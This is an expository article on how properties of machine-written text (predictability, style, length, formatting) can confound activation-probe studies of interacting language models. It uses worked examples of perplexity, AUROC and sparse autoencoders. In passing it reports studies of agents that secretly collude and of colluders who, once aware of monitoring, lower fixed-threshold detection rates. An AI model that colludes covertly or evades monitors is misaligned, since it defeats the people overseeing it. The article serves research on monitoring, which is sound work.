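# Machine-generated text as a confound in studies of activations when language models interact

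## What is measured when language models read each other's messages

Large language models are programs that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers increasingly connect several of them, so that one model's output becomes another's input. The connected models negotiate, sit on committees, review code or talk. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal computations of such models, have begun to record those computations during these exchanges, and some report patterns that they attribute to the interaction itself. *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the internal state of one conversing model can be partly predicted from that of its partner. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) presents detectors that identify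 groups of secretly colluding agents from their internal states.

Such patterns can arise from the text itself. Messages written by models tend to be more predictable to other models than human writing is, and they have a distinctive style and formatting. These properties also affect a model's activations, whether or not anything is happening between the agents. Judging how far this is a problem requires knowing what the recordings contain.

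### From tokens to activations

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. At each position, a layer uses an attention step to bring in information from that position and earlier ones, then passes the result through a small feed-forward network. The layer adds each step's output to the vector at that position, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token and adds it to the input, and the process repeats.

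The activations are the vectors that the model computes as it processes text, one per layer and token position. Llama-2-13B-Chat, a mid-sized model that Meta released in 2023, produces 41 vectors per token (one from the initial lookup and 40 from the layers), each with 5,120 numbers. A message of 100 tokens therefore produces about 21 million numbers. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) describes activations as encoding the input in increasingly contextualised ways. For example, the first vector for "bank" is the same in any sentence, but twenty layers later it depends on whether the sentence is about a river or a loan.

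Studies of interacting models keep only some of the models' activations. Zhang and colleagues take the vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the model replies, because attention allows that position to gather information from everything before it. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, uses activations from six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth, at the tokens of the final user and assistant turns. The choice affects what a result can mean, because a vector at the end of the prompt reflects the whole conversation, including the model's instructions and its own earlier replies, and not just the partner's latest message.

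### Probes and AUROC

Nobody can read 5,120 numbers by eye, so researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations. The usual kind is linear. For an activation vector $h$ it computes

$$P(\text{label}=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training picks the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that best fit a set of labelled examples. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from work by Bürger and colleagues, who fed true and false statements to Llama-3-8B. Using activations from layer 12, with some intermediate processing, their classifier identified the truth of new statements with 94% accuracy.

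Only a probe's accuracy on new examples is worth reporting. With 1,600 training conversations and 5,120 numbers per vector, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing on new conversations rules out these chance fits, but not confounds. Training finds a direction that separates the labels, whatever the reason for the separation, so if one condition has longer messages in both the training and test sets, a probe may separate the conditions by length and still pass the test.

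The usual metric for detectors is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three collusion runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three control runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine possible pairs of a collusion run and a control run, the collusion run scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

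The AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. Adding 10 to all six would leave it at 0.89, but an alarm set to go off at 0.65 would then go off every time. Rose and colleagues cite follow-up work by Das and colleagues in which this difference mattered. When colluding agents knew they were being monitored, the probes largely kept their ranking, but the share of cases caught at a fixed threshold could drop sharply. Even an AUROC of 1 doesn't show which difference between the two sets of runs produced the ranking.

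### Surprisal and perplexity

Predictability has an exact definition. The surprisal of a token $x_t$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives it after the tokens before it:

$$s(x_t) = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal over the $N$ tokens of a text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} s(x_t)\right).$$

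If the scoring model gives the three tokens of a message probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprisals are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, the mean is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's average uncertainty per token equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. In a message this short, replacing the last token with an unusual one of probability 1/1000, whose surprisal is 6.91, raises the mean to about 3.00 and the perplexity fivefold, to about 20.

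Both quantities depend on the text, the scoring model and the context. A reply that is improbable on its own may be predictable after the question it answers, and a message that is probable under one model may be improbable under another. A study that reports perplexity therefore has to name the scoring model and state how much of the conversation that model was given.

When the reader model (the model whose activations the researchers record) is also the scoring model, its last-layer activation vector at each position determines the probabilities for the next token, and so the surprisal of whichever token follows. Low perplexity means that these vectors usually gave high probability to the token that came next.

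### What the studies compare

A pattern in activations is hard to interpret without a comparison. Multi-agent studies mostly compare activations across different partners, agent instructions, mixes of models or points in time.

Some studies that compare human and model partners use real people, while others use a model labeled as human. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) had people play a game of short descriptions with either another person or GPT-5, but it studied only behaviour and didn't record activations. Metzgar did record activations in *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, where Llama-2-13B-Chat talked to other copies of itself and its instructions named the partner as a human or an AI. *Comparing LLM and Human Responses to Human- and AI-labeled Partners* used the same method in 2,000 simulated conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo to separate the effect of the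 label from real differences between partners.

Rose and colleagues compare runs with collusion to control runs without it. In the core part of their benchmark, NARCBench, four agents form a committee and vote on a binary choice. In a collusion run, some of them first confer in a private channel and then try to steer the vote while hiding that they are working together. They run each of the 50 scenarios both ways, and the AUROC measures how well a score computed from the activations distinguishes collusion runs from control runs.

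Zhang and colleagues compared different pairings of language models. They formed 21 pairs from six Mistral and Llama models, matching each model with itself and with every other. The pairs role-played social scenarios, such as haggling over a television, for at most eight turns. For each pair, the researchers fitted a linear map from one agent's activations to the other's and measured how much of the variation it explained in conversations not used for fitting. Their synchrony score averages this measure over layers and both directions, using zero for any map that does worse than always predicting the mean.

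Finally, a study can follow the same agents from early rounds to late ones to see whether they drift or converge. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) does this using only the text, in a simulation where agents talk over discrete rounds without a set task or reward. Comparing activations in the same way is complicated because, when agents can see their full history, the context is longer in late rounds and consists mostly of text the models wrote.

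### Everything arrives as text

For an agent that takes in only text and whose weights (the numbers fixed in training) do not change, the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ is a function of the tokens up to that point:

$$h_{\ell,t} = f_\ell(x_1, \dots, x_t;\ \theta),$$

with $\theta$ standing for the weights. Rose and colleagues build the same assumption into their formal framework, where an agent is a function of its context history and a set of frozen weights. Sampling does introduce chance, but only after the model has computed the activations, and the sampled token then enters the context like any other. What remains is small numerical variation, since computers round slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many inputs they process at once.

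Suppose a researcher saves a conversation between two agents and later feeds the saved tokens to a fresh copy of the reader. The activations will be the same, up to rounding, even though no partner is present, because the interaction affects the reader only through the text.

"Text" here means everything in the context, including the system prompt, a label such as "a human", messages from a private channel and the reading model's own previous replies. Retrieved memories also count. The agents in the semantic collapse simulation store their history in external databases, but a memory affects the model only once the software has retrieved it and put it into the prompt.

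The rule fails if someone retrains the models between rounds or edits their activations directly. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) reports an example of direct editing, in which a model processed a transcript with and without steering (adding a chosen vector to its activations during processing). Models keep a cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and the steering changed that cache. In one session, the model later preferred one option over another by 3.53 nats (units of natural-log probability) with the steered cache and by 1.78 without it. The rule would also fail for agents that pass each other caches or vectors instead of words, but it holds for ordinary agents that exchange messages.

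Interaction patterns can still be real, because a model can infer a good deal from the text it reads. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a study of models playing repeated games, compared a probe on the hidden states with a baseline that had only the visible features of the game, such as the payoffs and the round number. The baseline predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did. For the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium, the baseline stayed at chance while the probe did well above chance. The information must have come from the prompt, but the model had computed something from it that the baseline could not. A claim about interaction needs this kind of result. However, the baseline covered only game variables, and a conversation in free language also varies in tone, length and layout.

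Researchers therefore have to determine which aspect of the text a pattern comes from. In the television scenario, the seller asks for $500 and the buyer offers $350. The buyer's message has content (a lower price), is a reply to the seller's demand, and has surface properties (length, style, formatting and predictability). A message the same buyer wrote while negotiating over a used car would share most of those surface properties but would not be a reply to anything this seller wrote. If the seller's activations show the pattern after either message, the pattern does not depend on the exchange between these two agents.

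Surface properties of the text can differ between conditions because the writer differs, both when a person is compared with GPT-5 and when a same-model pair is compared with a mixed one. In the second comparison, the text's predictability to the reader should also change. A model tends to sample tokens it gives high probability, and Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens further. A reader with the same weights should therefore also assign the text high probability, although its instructions differ from the writer's. This is an inference from how sampling works, and it does not establish the size of the effect.

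Using a single model for every message does not remove the problem, because the same weights can produce different text under different prompts. In the description game, a prompt asking for short, humanlike descriptions made GPT-5's turns much shorter than under the default prompt, and messages were no longer significantly longer than those between two people. Only 12% of players took the default version for a human, compared with 59% for the humanlike version and 84% for actual humans.

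A label alone can have a similar effect. When Metzgar changed only the partner's stated identity, 17 of 23 measures of the conversations differed, with more questions and filler words for "human" partners and more politeness for "AI" ones. Word count did not differ, so a check on length would have missed the change. A probe recovered the label with 79.5% accuracy at its best layer. In a control version where "a human" or "an AI" appeared as a meaningless codeword, none of the 23 measures differed, and the best probe reached 55.0%. The probe did well only when the style also changed, so its accuracy alone cannot separate a representation of the partner from the altered style of the conversation.

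Collusion experiments can have the same problem. The same model writes the messages of both colluders and honest agents, but the colluders have been given extra instructions and have talked privately. If that makes their public messages longer or more guarded, a detector could reach a high AUROC from those differences alone.

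## How messages written by models differ from other text

A reader model can predict a message well when the writer had few likely ways to continue at each point and the reader's probabilities are close to the writer's. Both conditions often hold when one model writes for another. Models also have habits of vocabulary, layout and phrasing, and some of these remain in a message even when the reader is not told who wrote it.

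### Entropy and divergence

Let $p$ be the generator's probabilities for the next token and $q$ the reader's. For tokens drawn from $p$, the reader's expected surprisal is

$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)}_{H(p)} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The first term, $H(p)$, is the generator's entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the reader from the generator, which is zero when their probabilities agree and positive otherwise.

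The sampling temperature $T$ changes both terms. It raises each of the model's probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the reader is a copy with the same context. At temperature 1, the divergence is zero, the entropy is 0.940 nats and the reader's perplexity is $e^{0.940}$, or about 2.56. At temperature 0.5, squaring the probabilities gives 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which rescale to 0.942 for the first token and 0.019 for each of the others. The reader's expected surprisal is then $0.942 \times 0.357 + 0.058 \times 2.303 = 0.469$ nats, and its perplexity is about 1.60.

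| Sampling temperature | Probability of the top token | Entropy | Divergence | Reader's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.284 | 0.185 | 1.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.607 | 0.055 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.940 | 0 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 1.275 | 0.116 | 4.02 |

Sharpening makes the distribution the generator samples from diverge from the reader's probabilities, but the fall in entropy outweighs this divergence. This holds in general for a reader with the generator's unsharpened probabilities $q$. If $\beta = 1/T$, the expected surprisal changes with $\beta$ at a rate of $-\mathrm{Var}(\ln q)$. Since a variance is never negative, lowering the temperature never raises the expected surprisal.

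Lowering the generator's temperature can also raise perplexity if the reader's predictions differ from the generator's. Suppose the reader assigns probability 0.1 to the generator's most likely token and 0.7 to one of the other three. The reader's perplexity rises from 8.23 at temperature 1 to 9.63 at temperature 0.5, because the generator picks its most likely token more often.

Two copies of one model also make somewhat different predictions in practice, because each has its own context. For example, a seller's instructions may include a lowest acceptable price that is missing from the buyer's context, so the two copies will assign different probabilities to the next figure.

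When a person writes the text, nobody knows $p$, so researchers can measure only the sum of the two terms. The formula also doesn't guarantee that human text will score higher. If a model had learned the probabilities of human writing perfectly and sampled at temperature 1, its own text would be just as predictable to it as human text. Any gap must come from sharpening, errors in how models fit human writing, or later training that narrows their choices.

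### Perplexity of human and model text

*MAGE* (2023), a detection benchmark with texts from 27 models that predate the current ones, found that machine text had notably lower average perplexity than human text. Its best detector tended to misclassify predictable human texts as machine-written.

Chang, Guo and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how a model reads text from a copy of itself, in *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis*. They gave 1,000 human texts from each of four collections to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and to a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 trained to follow instructions. Each model edited the human texts, wrote new ones from a title, topic or summary, and scored all the texts.

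| Collection | Llama-3: human text | its edits | its own writing | GPT-2: human text | its edits | its own writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 28.02 | 8.47 | 2.93 | 47.15 | 34.69 | 21.76 |
| News | 12.84 | 8.39 | 8.21 | 23.14 | 36.18 | 23.95 |
| Encyclopedia | 9.71 | 6.41 | 2.56 | 26.10 | 33.87 | 21.67 |
| Scientific abstracts | 20.11 | 8.71 | 2.98 | 44.09 | 36.07 | 24.11 |
| Overall | 17.67 | 7.99 | 4.17 | 35.12 | 35.20 | 22.87 |

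Llama-3's perplexity on its own writing is about a quarter of its perplexity on human text, and its perplexity on its edits falls in between. For news, however, the prompt for a new article contained human-written highlights instead of a short title, and the new articles were hardly more predictable than the edits. An agent that summarises or amends a document written by a person may therefore produce messages with much higher perplexity than its free writing.

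GPT-2 is an exception to the usual pattern, in which a model's own text is more predictable to it than human text. Its edits of news and encyclopedia articles were less predictable to it than the human originals, and the news articles it wrote itself were about as predictable as the originals. The algorithm that Chang and colleagues describe draws tokens directly from the model's probabilities, without any sharpening to lower the entropy. GPT-2 was also never trained to follow instructions, and its "edits" may have strayed from the source.

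Machine text still has lower perplexity than human text when a separate model does the scoring, although the divergence term no longer favours the generator in the same way. *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) used RAID, a 2024 benchmark with eight genres and 11 generators, including GPT-2, GPT-4 and Mistral. GPT-2's perplexity averaged 7.1 on the machine texts and 23.1 on the human ones.

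Genre affects perplexity about as much as authorship does in these data. When scored with GPT-Neo, another small open model, human texts ranged from 7.3 for recipes to 29.9 for poems. Machine-written poems had a perplexity of 7.3, the same as human recipes. When scored with GPT-2, they had a perplexity of 15.4, well above the 9.4 for human recipes. If people and models write about different things in a study, the perplexity gap between them could vanish or reverse.

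*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) reports a smaller difference from a smaller test, which used 200 samples from the M4 collection. The machine text in these samples came mostly from Bloomz, an older open model. GPT-2's mean perplexity was 40.0 on the human text and 30.2 on the machine text, with spreads of 19.3 and 12.2, so the two groups overlap heavily.

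They also tried Binoculars, a detector that scores a text by a ratio of perplexities. It classified only 50.3% of texts correctly, but its AUROC was 0.217, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The scores ranked about 78% of pairs the wrong way round, so reversing them would give an AUROC of 0.783. The sign of the score may have been set backwards. The low accuracy therefore doesn't show that perplexity ratios are uninformative about who wrote these texts.

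*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest control on content of these studies and is the only one to use a current generator. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model, 500 news articles by 50 authors and asked it to rewrite each one in its own words with the same facts. It refused four. Across the other 496 pairs, mean surprisal under OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, was 2.952 for the originals and 2.755 for the rewrites. If those are natural logarithms (the paper doesn't give the base), the corresponding perplexities are about 19.1 and 15.7.

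Even this drop could have another explanation. The average is per token, and the rewrites use longer and rarer words, which a tokenizer tends to split into more pieces. The first piece of a rare word may be surprising, but the rest are often nearly certain, so the extra pieces could lower the average without making any word easier to predict. Cekini and colleagues report length in words, not tokens, so the size of this effect is unknown.

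Human perplexity is about 3.3 times the machine figure in RAID, 1.3 times in the M4 sample and 1.2 times in the rewrites. The designs differ too much to show whether newer models write less predictably. A rewrite has to keep the original's names, numbers and quotations, and the Llama-3 results suggest that working from human text is enough to shrink the gap. The separate scorers were also small models, and the texts were whole documents. None of these studies measured messages that agents wrote to each other, so the direction of the gap is better established than its size in a multi-agent experiment.

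### Vocabulary, length and compressibility

Predictable text can still have a wide vocabulary. In the rewrites that Cekini and colleagues studied, average word length rose from 4.95 to 5.25 characters, average word frequency fell by 7.6%, and a standard measure of lexical diversity rose by 32%. They point out that frequency and surprisal differ, because a word can be rare in English and still be easy to predict in its sentence.

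Creanga and Dinu also found that machine text was more predictable to GPT-2 than human text but harder to compress. They compressed each text with gzip, which saves space by replacing repeated strings. Human text shrank to 54.1% of its original size and machine text to 58.7%. They suggest that models make safe choices at each step while drawing on a wider vocabulary than people do.

Length may explain part of this. A short text has fewer repeated strings for gzip to replace, and the machine texts were probably shorter, since they averaged 50 verbs and the human texts 62. The RAID figures in La Cava and Tagarelli support this explanation. GPT-3's texts compressed less well than human texts in seven of the eight genres, and in all seven they were less than 60% as long. In the eighth, encyclopedia articles, the lengths were close (186 words against 200) and the machine text compressed better.

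Across all 11 generators, however, machine text compressed better than human text in every genre. Some of the older and smaller models in the benchmark produced degenerate text, which is often repetitive and would push the averages in that direction. Compressibility isn't a substitute for perplexity, because gzip responds to repetition within a text, while perplexity also depends on what a language model has learned about the language.

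Length also affects a result from Creanga and Dinu, who measured verb diversity, the number of different verbs divided by the total number of verbs. It was 0.57 for human text and 0.77 for machine text, and it rose to 0.92 after Mistral-7B rewrote the machine text three times to make it sound more human. But the rewrites averaged only 18 verbs. This ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer and verbs recur, so much of the rise may come from the rewrites being shorter. The diversity measure in the news study is less sensitive to length, which makes its 32% increase more convincing.

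Model text can be shorter or longer than human text depending on the genre, so no single length correction would work for all of it. In RAID, machine-written book texts averaged 270 words, compared with 505 for human ones, while machine-written encyclopedia articles averaged 298 words, compared with 204 for human ones.

### Formatting and signatures

Human and model text can differ in layout because of the writers or because of how the data was prepared. In RAID, machine texts averaged between 2.4 and 18.6 paragraphs, depending on genre, while the human texts had exactly one paragraph in every genre, including poetry. The human line breaks were probably lost before the analysis, since people rarely write 360-word poems without a break.

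*Luminol-AIDetect* shuffles a text and measures how much its perplexity rises. It reorders the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if the paragraph has only one sentence. Under GPT-Neo, shuffling raised the perplexity of machine-written news from 4.4 to 66.0, but that of human-written news only from 13.0 to 16.7. La Cava and Tagarelli attribute this difference to a structural fragility in machine text.

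Paragraph breaks offer a simpler explanation for much of the contrast. GPT-3's news texts had about one sentence per paragraph, so the procedure mostly scrambled words in them, while it only moved whole sentences in the human articles. Machine-written scientific abstracts had far fewer paragraphs, and the contrast largely disappears for abstracts, where perplexity rose from 4.8 to 7.3 for machine text and from 11.7 to 15.5 for human text.

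Individual models also have recognisable styles. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, tested this on outputs from a system in which several models assess political statements. Four commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large) each analysed 55 statements five times, and texts from two open models formed a fifth class. All the models had the same instructions and a temperature of 0.3, and the texts contained no model names. The models did not exchange messages, so the result concerns the kind of text that agents produce, not a live discussion.

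Dietrich trained a small classifier, T5-base, to identify the source of each text. On 24 statements excluded from its training data, it reached an F1 score of 0.978 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). GPT-5.2 had an easily spotted signature, the phrase "not verifiable as stated", which it used almost without variation. Claude's analyses had a consistent layout, and the classifier identified all of them correctly.

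Each model's signature accounts for little of its wording. On a scale of word overlap from 0 to 1, two runs by one model on the same statement scored 0.589. Two texts by one model on different statements scored 0.104, barely more than texts by different models, which scored 0.082. Word choice depends mostly on the subject, but a trained classifier can still identify which model wrote a text.

Other language models varied in how well they could identify which model wrote a text without training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 of 0.705 when choosing among the four commercial models, while Llama-3.3-70B was near chance. With 40 labelled examples, Claude's F1 rose to 0.996 and Llama's only to 0.387. A signature that one classifier can use may not help another model, at least judging by its answers.

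Removing a few telltale phrases would probably not make model text neutral. Creanga and Dinu attacked a trained detector by swapping words one at a time, and on 49 of 50 samples no swap lowered the score enough to be worth making. The detector also flagged nearly all texts that Mistral-7B wrote for a five-year-old, and 95% of the texts that Mistral-7B had rewritten to sound human. But it also labelled 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine text, so it may be responding largely to formality, which is also found in human writing.

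### When agent messages are harder to predict

High-temperature sampling is the clearest exception in theory. In the four-token example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the reader's perplexity from 2.56 to 4.02. The perplexity approaches 6.15 at very high temperatures, as the generator comes to pick evenly among the four tokens. Dietrich expects signatures to weaken at temperatures of 0.7 and above, but tested only 0.3.

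Watermarking also makes text less predictable. Chang and colleagues propose a method that raises the scores of a randomly chosen half of the vocabulary during generation, so that a later test can recognise the text. It increased GPT-2's perplexity on its own writing from 22.87 to 31.37, and Llama-3's from 4.17 to 5.20. Both watermarked figures were still below those for human text.

Technical shorthand and structured data are common in agent systems, but none of these studies measured their perplexity, so the example here uses assumed probabilities. Suppose one agent sends another a record in JSON, a format that puts named fields inside brackets and quotation marks. The model reading it might give each bracket, quotation mark and field name a probability of 0.98, and each token of an unfamiliar order number a probability of 1/1000, for surprisals of 0.02 and 6.91 nats. If a quarter of the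 tokens belong to order numbers, the perplexity of the message is about 5.7. If half do, it is about 32, nearly twice the average of 17 that GPT-Neo gave the human texts in RAID.

Average surprisal hides an uneven pattern, in which very surprising tokens interrupt long runs of near-certain ones. Surprisal also changes over a conversation. The reader can copy an order number that has already appeared in its context, so the number's surprisal can drop sharply at the second mention. Similarly, an abbreviation that two agents have used for ten rounds may be easy for either of them to predict but hard for a scoring model that sees only the latest message.

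## How the text changes the reader model's activations

A message changes the reader model's activations through its tokens, its length, and the predictions the reader makes while processing it. Most of the evidence comes from research on detecting machine-written text, where a single model reads finished documents and nobody replies. Interaction therefore cannot explain any differences found there, but the effects may differ in size for chat messages.

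### Tokens and formatting marks

Two messages that differ only in a bullet mark have different activations at that mark, starting with the token embedding. Attention then carries information about the mark to later positions, so the activations there can change too.

When researchers average over a message, formatting shifts the result in proportion to its frequency. Suppose 10 of every 100 tokens in a model's messages are layout marks, compared with 2 of every 100 in a person's. If $m$ is the average vector for marks and $w$ the average for words, the two message averages differ by

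$$(0.10\,m + 0.90\,w) - (0.02\,m + 0.98\,w) = 0.08\,(m - w).$$

A probe can use the direction $m - w$ to separate the messages even if the vectors for words are the same in both.

Some punctuation patterns appear almost only in human text or almost only in machine text. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to distinguish human from machine-written peer reviews and examined its activations. One component of the activations, labelled as responding to double colons after bold headings, was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. Another, labelled as responding to a closing parenthesis followed by a full stop, was active in 45,779 human reviews and 30 machine ones.

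### Predictions

The last-layer vector also contains the reader's prediction of the next token. In the usual design, the model scores each candidate token by multiplying this vector, after normalisation, by an output vector for that token. For two candidates $a$ and $b$ with output vectors $u_a$ and $u_b$,

$$(u_a - u_b)\cdot h = \ln\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}.$$

If the reader gives its top candidate a probability of 0.90 and the runner-up 0.05, the left side of the equation is 2.89. With probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, it is 0.41. The last-layer vectors must therefore differ between text that leaves the reader confident and text that leaves it unsure. Earlier layers add to the same running sum and probably carry part of this difference, but the equation does not determine how much.

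Confidence and surprisal differ, however. Two messages that both begin "I can offer you $" produce the same activations up to and including the dollar sign, even if one continues with "350" and the other with the more surprising "351.17". The surprising token affects only the activations at its own position and later ones.

Perplexity is related to activations mainly through the reader model's confidence. If the reader's probabilities match the writer's, the reader predicts low-perplexity text with confidence. Otherwise, it can be confident in wrong predictions, and two messages with the same perplexity can produce quite different activations.

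### Length and averaging

Averaging more tokens gives a less noisy result. If a message's $n$ token vectors were independent draws with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the expected squared length of their average would be

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar h \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{n}.$$

Activations averaged over short messages are more scattered and tend to be longer vectors than those averaged over long messages. Shortening a message from 100 tokens to 25 doubles the typical size of the random variation in its average. Two conditions with different message lengths can therefore differ in scatter and vector length even when the activations for individual tokens come from the same distribution.

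Message length also affects how easily a probe detects a difference. Suppose token scores are independent and normally distributed, and their means in two conditions differ by 0.2 standard deviations. A single token gives an AUROC of 0.56, an average over 25 tokens gives 0.76, and an average over 100 gives 0.92. Token scores within a real message are correlated, so AUROC would rise more slowly, but a study with longer messages could report a stronger pattern from the same difference per token.

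Finally, a message's length changes the mix of token positions in an average over the message. If a score is 0 for the first 20 tokens and 1 afterwards, its average is 0.2 for a 25-token message and 0.9 for a 200-token message.

### Last-token and mean readouts

How much each effect matters depends on which activations the researchers keep. The main choices are the vector at the last token and the mean over all tokens in the message. The comparison below follows from how transformers work and assumes that the last token is the end of the prompt, as in the synchrony study by Zhang and colleagues.

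| Property of the text | Last token of the prompt | Mean over the message |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and formatting | The token is often the same fixed marker in every run, so the message affects it only through attention | Every token counts directly, in proportion to its frequency |
| Predictability | The vector carries the prediction for the start of the reader's own reply | The mean carries the reader's typical confidence while reading |
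| Length | There is no averaging, but the length of the context can still have an effect | Length changes the noise and the mix of early and late positions |

If researchers instead read activations at the message's last token, that token's identity matters again, since one message may end in a question mark and another in a full stop. A sum or maximum over tokens can be even more sensitive to length than the mean. The sum grows with the number of tokens, and the maximum tends to rise because a longer message has more chances to contain a high value.

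### A reader model on human and machine text

*RepreGuard* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recorded the activations of models as they read human and machine text. The texts came from DetectRL, a benchmark with 2,800 pairs of human and machine texts in each of four domains: scientific abstracts, news, stories and Yelp reviews. ChatGPT, Claude Instant, PaLM and Llama-2-70B wrote the machine texts.

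They first compared the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 pairs. The activations looked similar for about the first 20 tokens and then diverged, with machine text consistently producing higher activations. The difference was small in layers 1 to 11 and larger in layers 12 to 32.

The paper shows the "higher activation level" as colours on a heat map but doesn't define the scale. For detection, Chen and colleagues measure how far activations lie along a direction fitted to separate the two kinds of text, and the heat map may show something similar. *Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) found that averaged vectors from the same model varied little in length across the same four domains, so the vectors are more likely to differ in direction than in length.

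The 20-token delay may also occur only in documents that start from an empty context. An agent's message usually follows instructions and earlier turns, which may include hundreds of tokens of model text.

To build the detector, Chen and colleagues subtracted the activations for the human text in each pair from those for the machine text. They then used principal component analysis to find the main direction in these differences at each layer. A text's score is its average position along these directions, over all tokens and layers. They fitted the detector on 512 pairs and tested it on 1,000, repeating this five times with resampled data.

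Liang and Li reran the method with the same reader model. The table gives the AUROC in percent, with the original figure before the rerun figure.

| Fitted on | Tested on ChatGPT | Llama-2-70B | PaLM | Claude Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.8 / 99.8 | 99.6 / 99.5 | 88.7 / 97.2 | 85.0 / 98.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 99.5 / 99.9 | 99.4 / 99.9 | 88.8 / 97.4 | 84.1 / 98.4 |
| PaLM | 98.4 / 99.9 | 98.5 / 99.9 | 93.4 / 97.0 | 90.6 / 96.3 |
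| Claude Instant | 97.2 / 99.9 | 97.5 / 99.9 | 87.8 / 95.1 | 92.8 / 98.4 |

In the original results, the detector averaged 96.3 when the same model wrote the fitting and test texts and 93.0 when different models did, though the paper gives 93.5 for the second case. It averaged 91.6 when Chen and colleagues instead fitted it on three domains and tested it on the fourth.

The original figures are probably not AUROCs in the usual sense. The single-run results for different reader models are all multiples of 0.05, as expected from averaging the accuracies on 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts at a fixed threshold. A true AUROC, computed over a million pairs, would rarely fall on those values. The figures for Binoculars, the perplexity-ratio detector, also change with the data used for fitting. Those data affect only its threshold, and a true AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. This would explain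 why the rerun figures are so much higher for PaLM and Claude Instant, since the ranking carried over to new generators better than the threshold did.

Later tokens were more useful than earlier ones. Performance peaked when Chen and colleagues fitted the directions on the last 10% of each text, stayed about level as they included up to the last 60%, and fell sharply beyond that. A last-token readout could therefore also contain information about who wrote the text, although Chen and colleagues did not test one in a conversation.

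The current token does not fully explain the scores. Among the 50 most frequent tokens in the last tenth of the texts, the same token generally scored higher in machine text than in human text. The gap was largest for adjectives, adverbs and pronouns and smallest for symbols. The preceding context must account for this gap, but its wording, layout and length could all contribute.

### What sparse autoencoders find in model text

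A direction that separates human from machine text is hard to interpret, because it can combine many properties. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to break an activation vector into simpler parts. It computes a long list of non-negative numbers, called features, and reconstructs the original vector from them:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

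Here $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, for example

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1.$$

There are many more features than numbers in the vector, but the penalty keeps all but a few features at zero for any one token. Researchers then look at the texts where a feature is active and try to work out what it responds to.

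In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) applied existing autoencoders to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They used texts from a 2025 competition in detecting machine-generated text, where the machine-written ones came from models ranging from T5 to GPT-4o. For each text, they summed each feature's activations over the tokens, then trained a classifier on the sums.

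They describe discourse features, which depend on long stretches of text; noise features, which respond to unnatural artefacts; and style features. To interpret a feature, they read the texts where its value was highest. They also steered the model by adding the feature's direction while it wrote, and had GPT-4o describe the change. The two methods often led to different interpretations.

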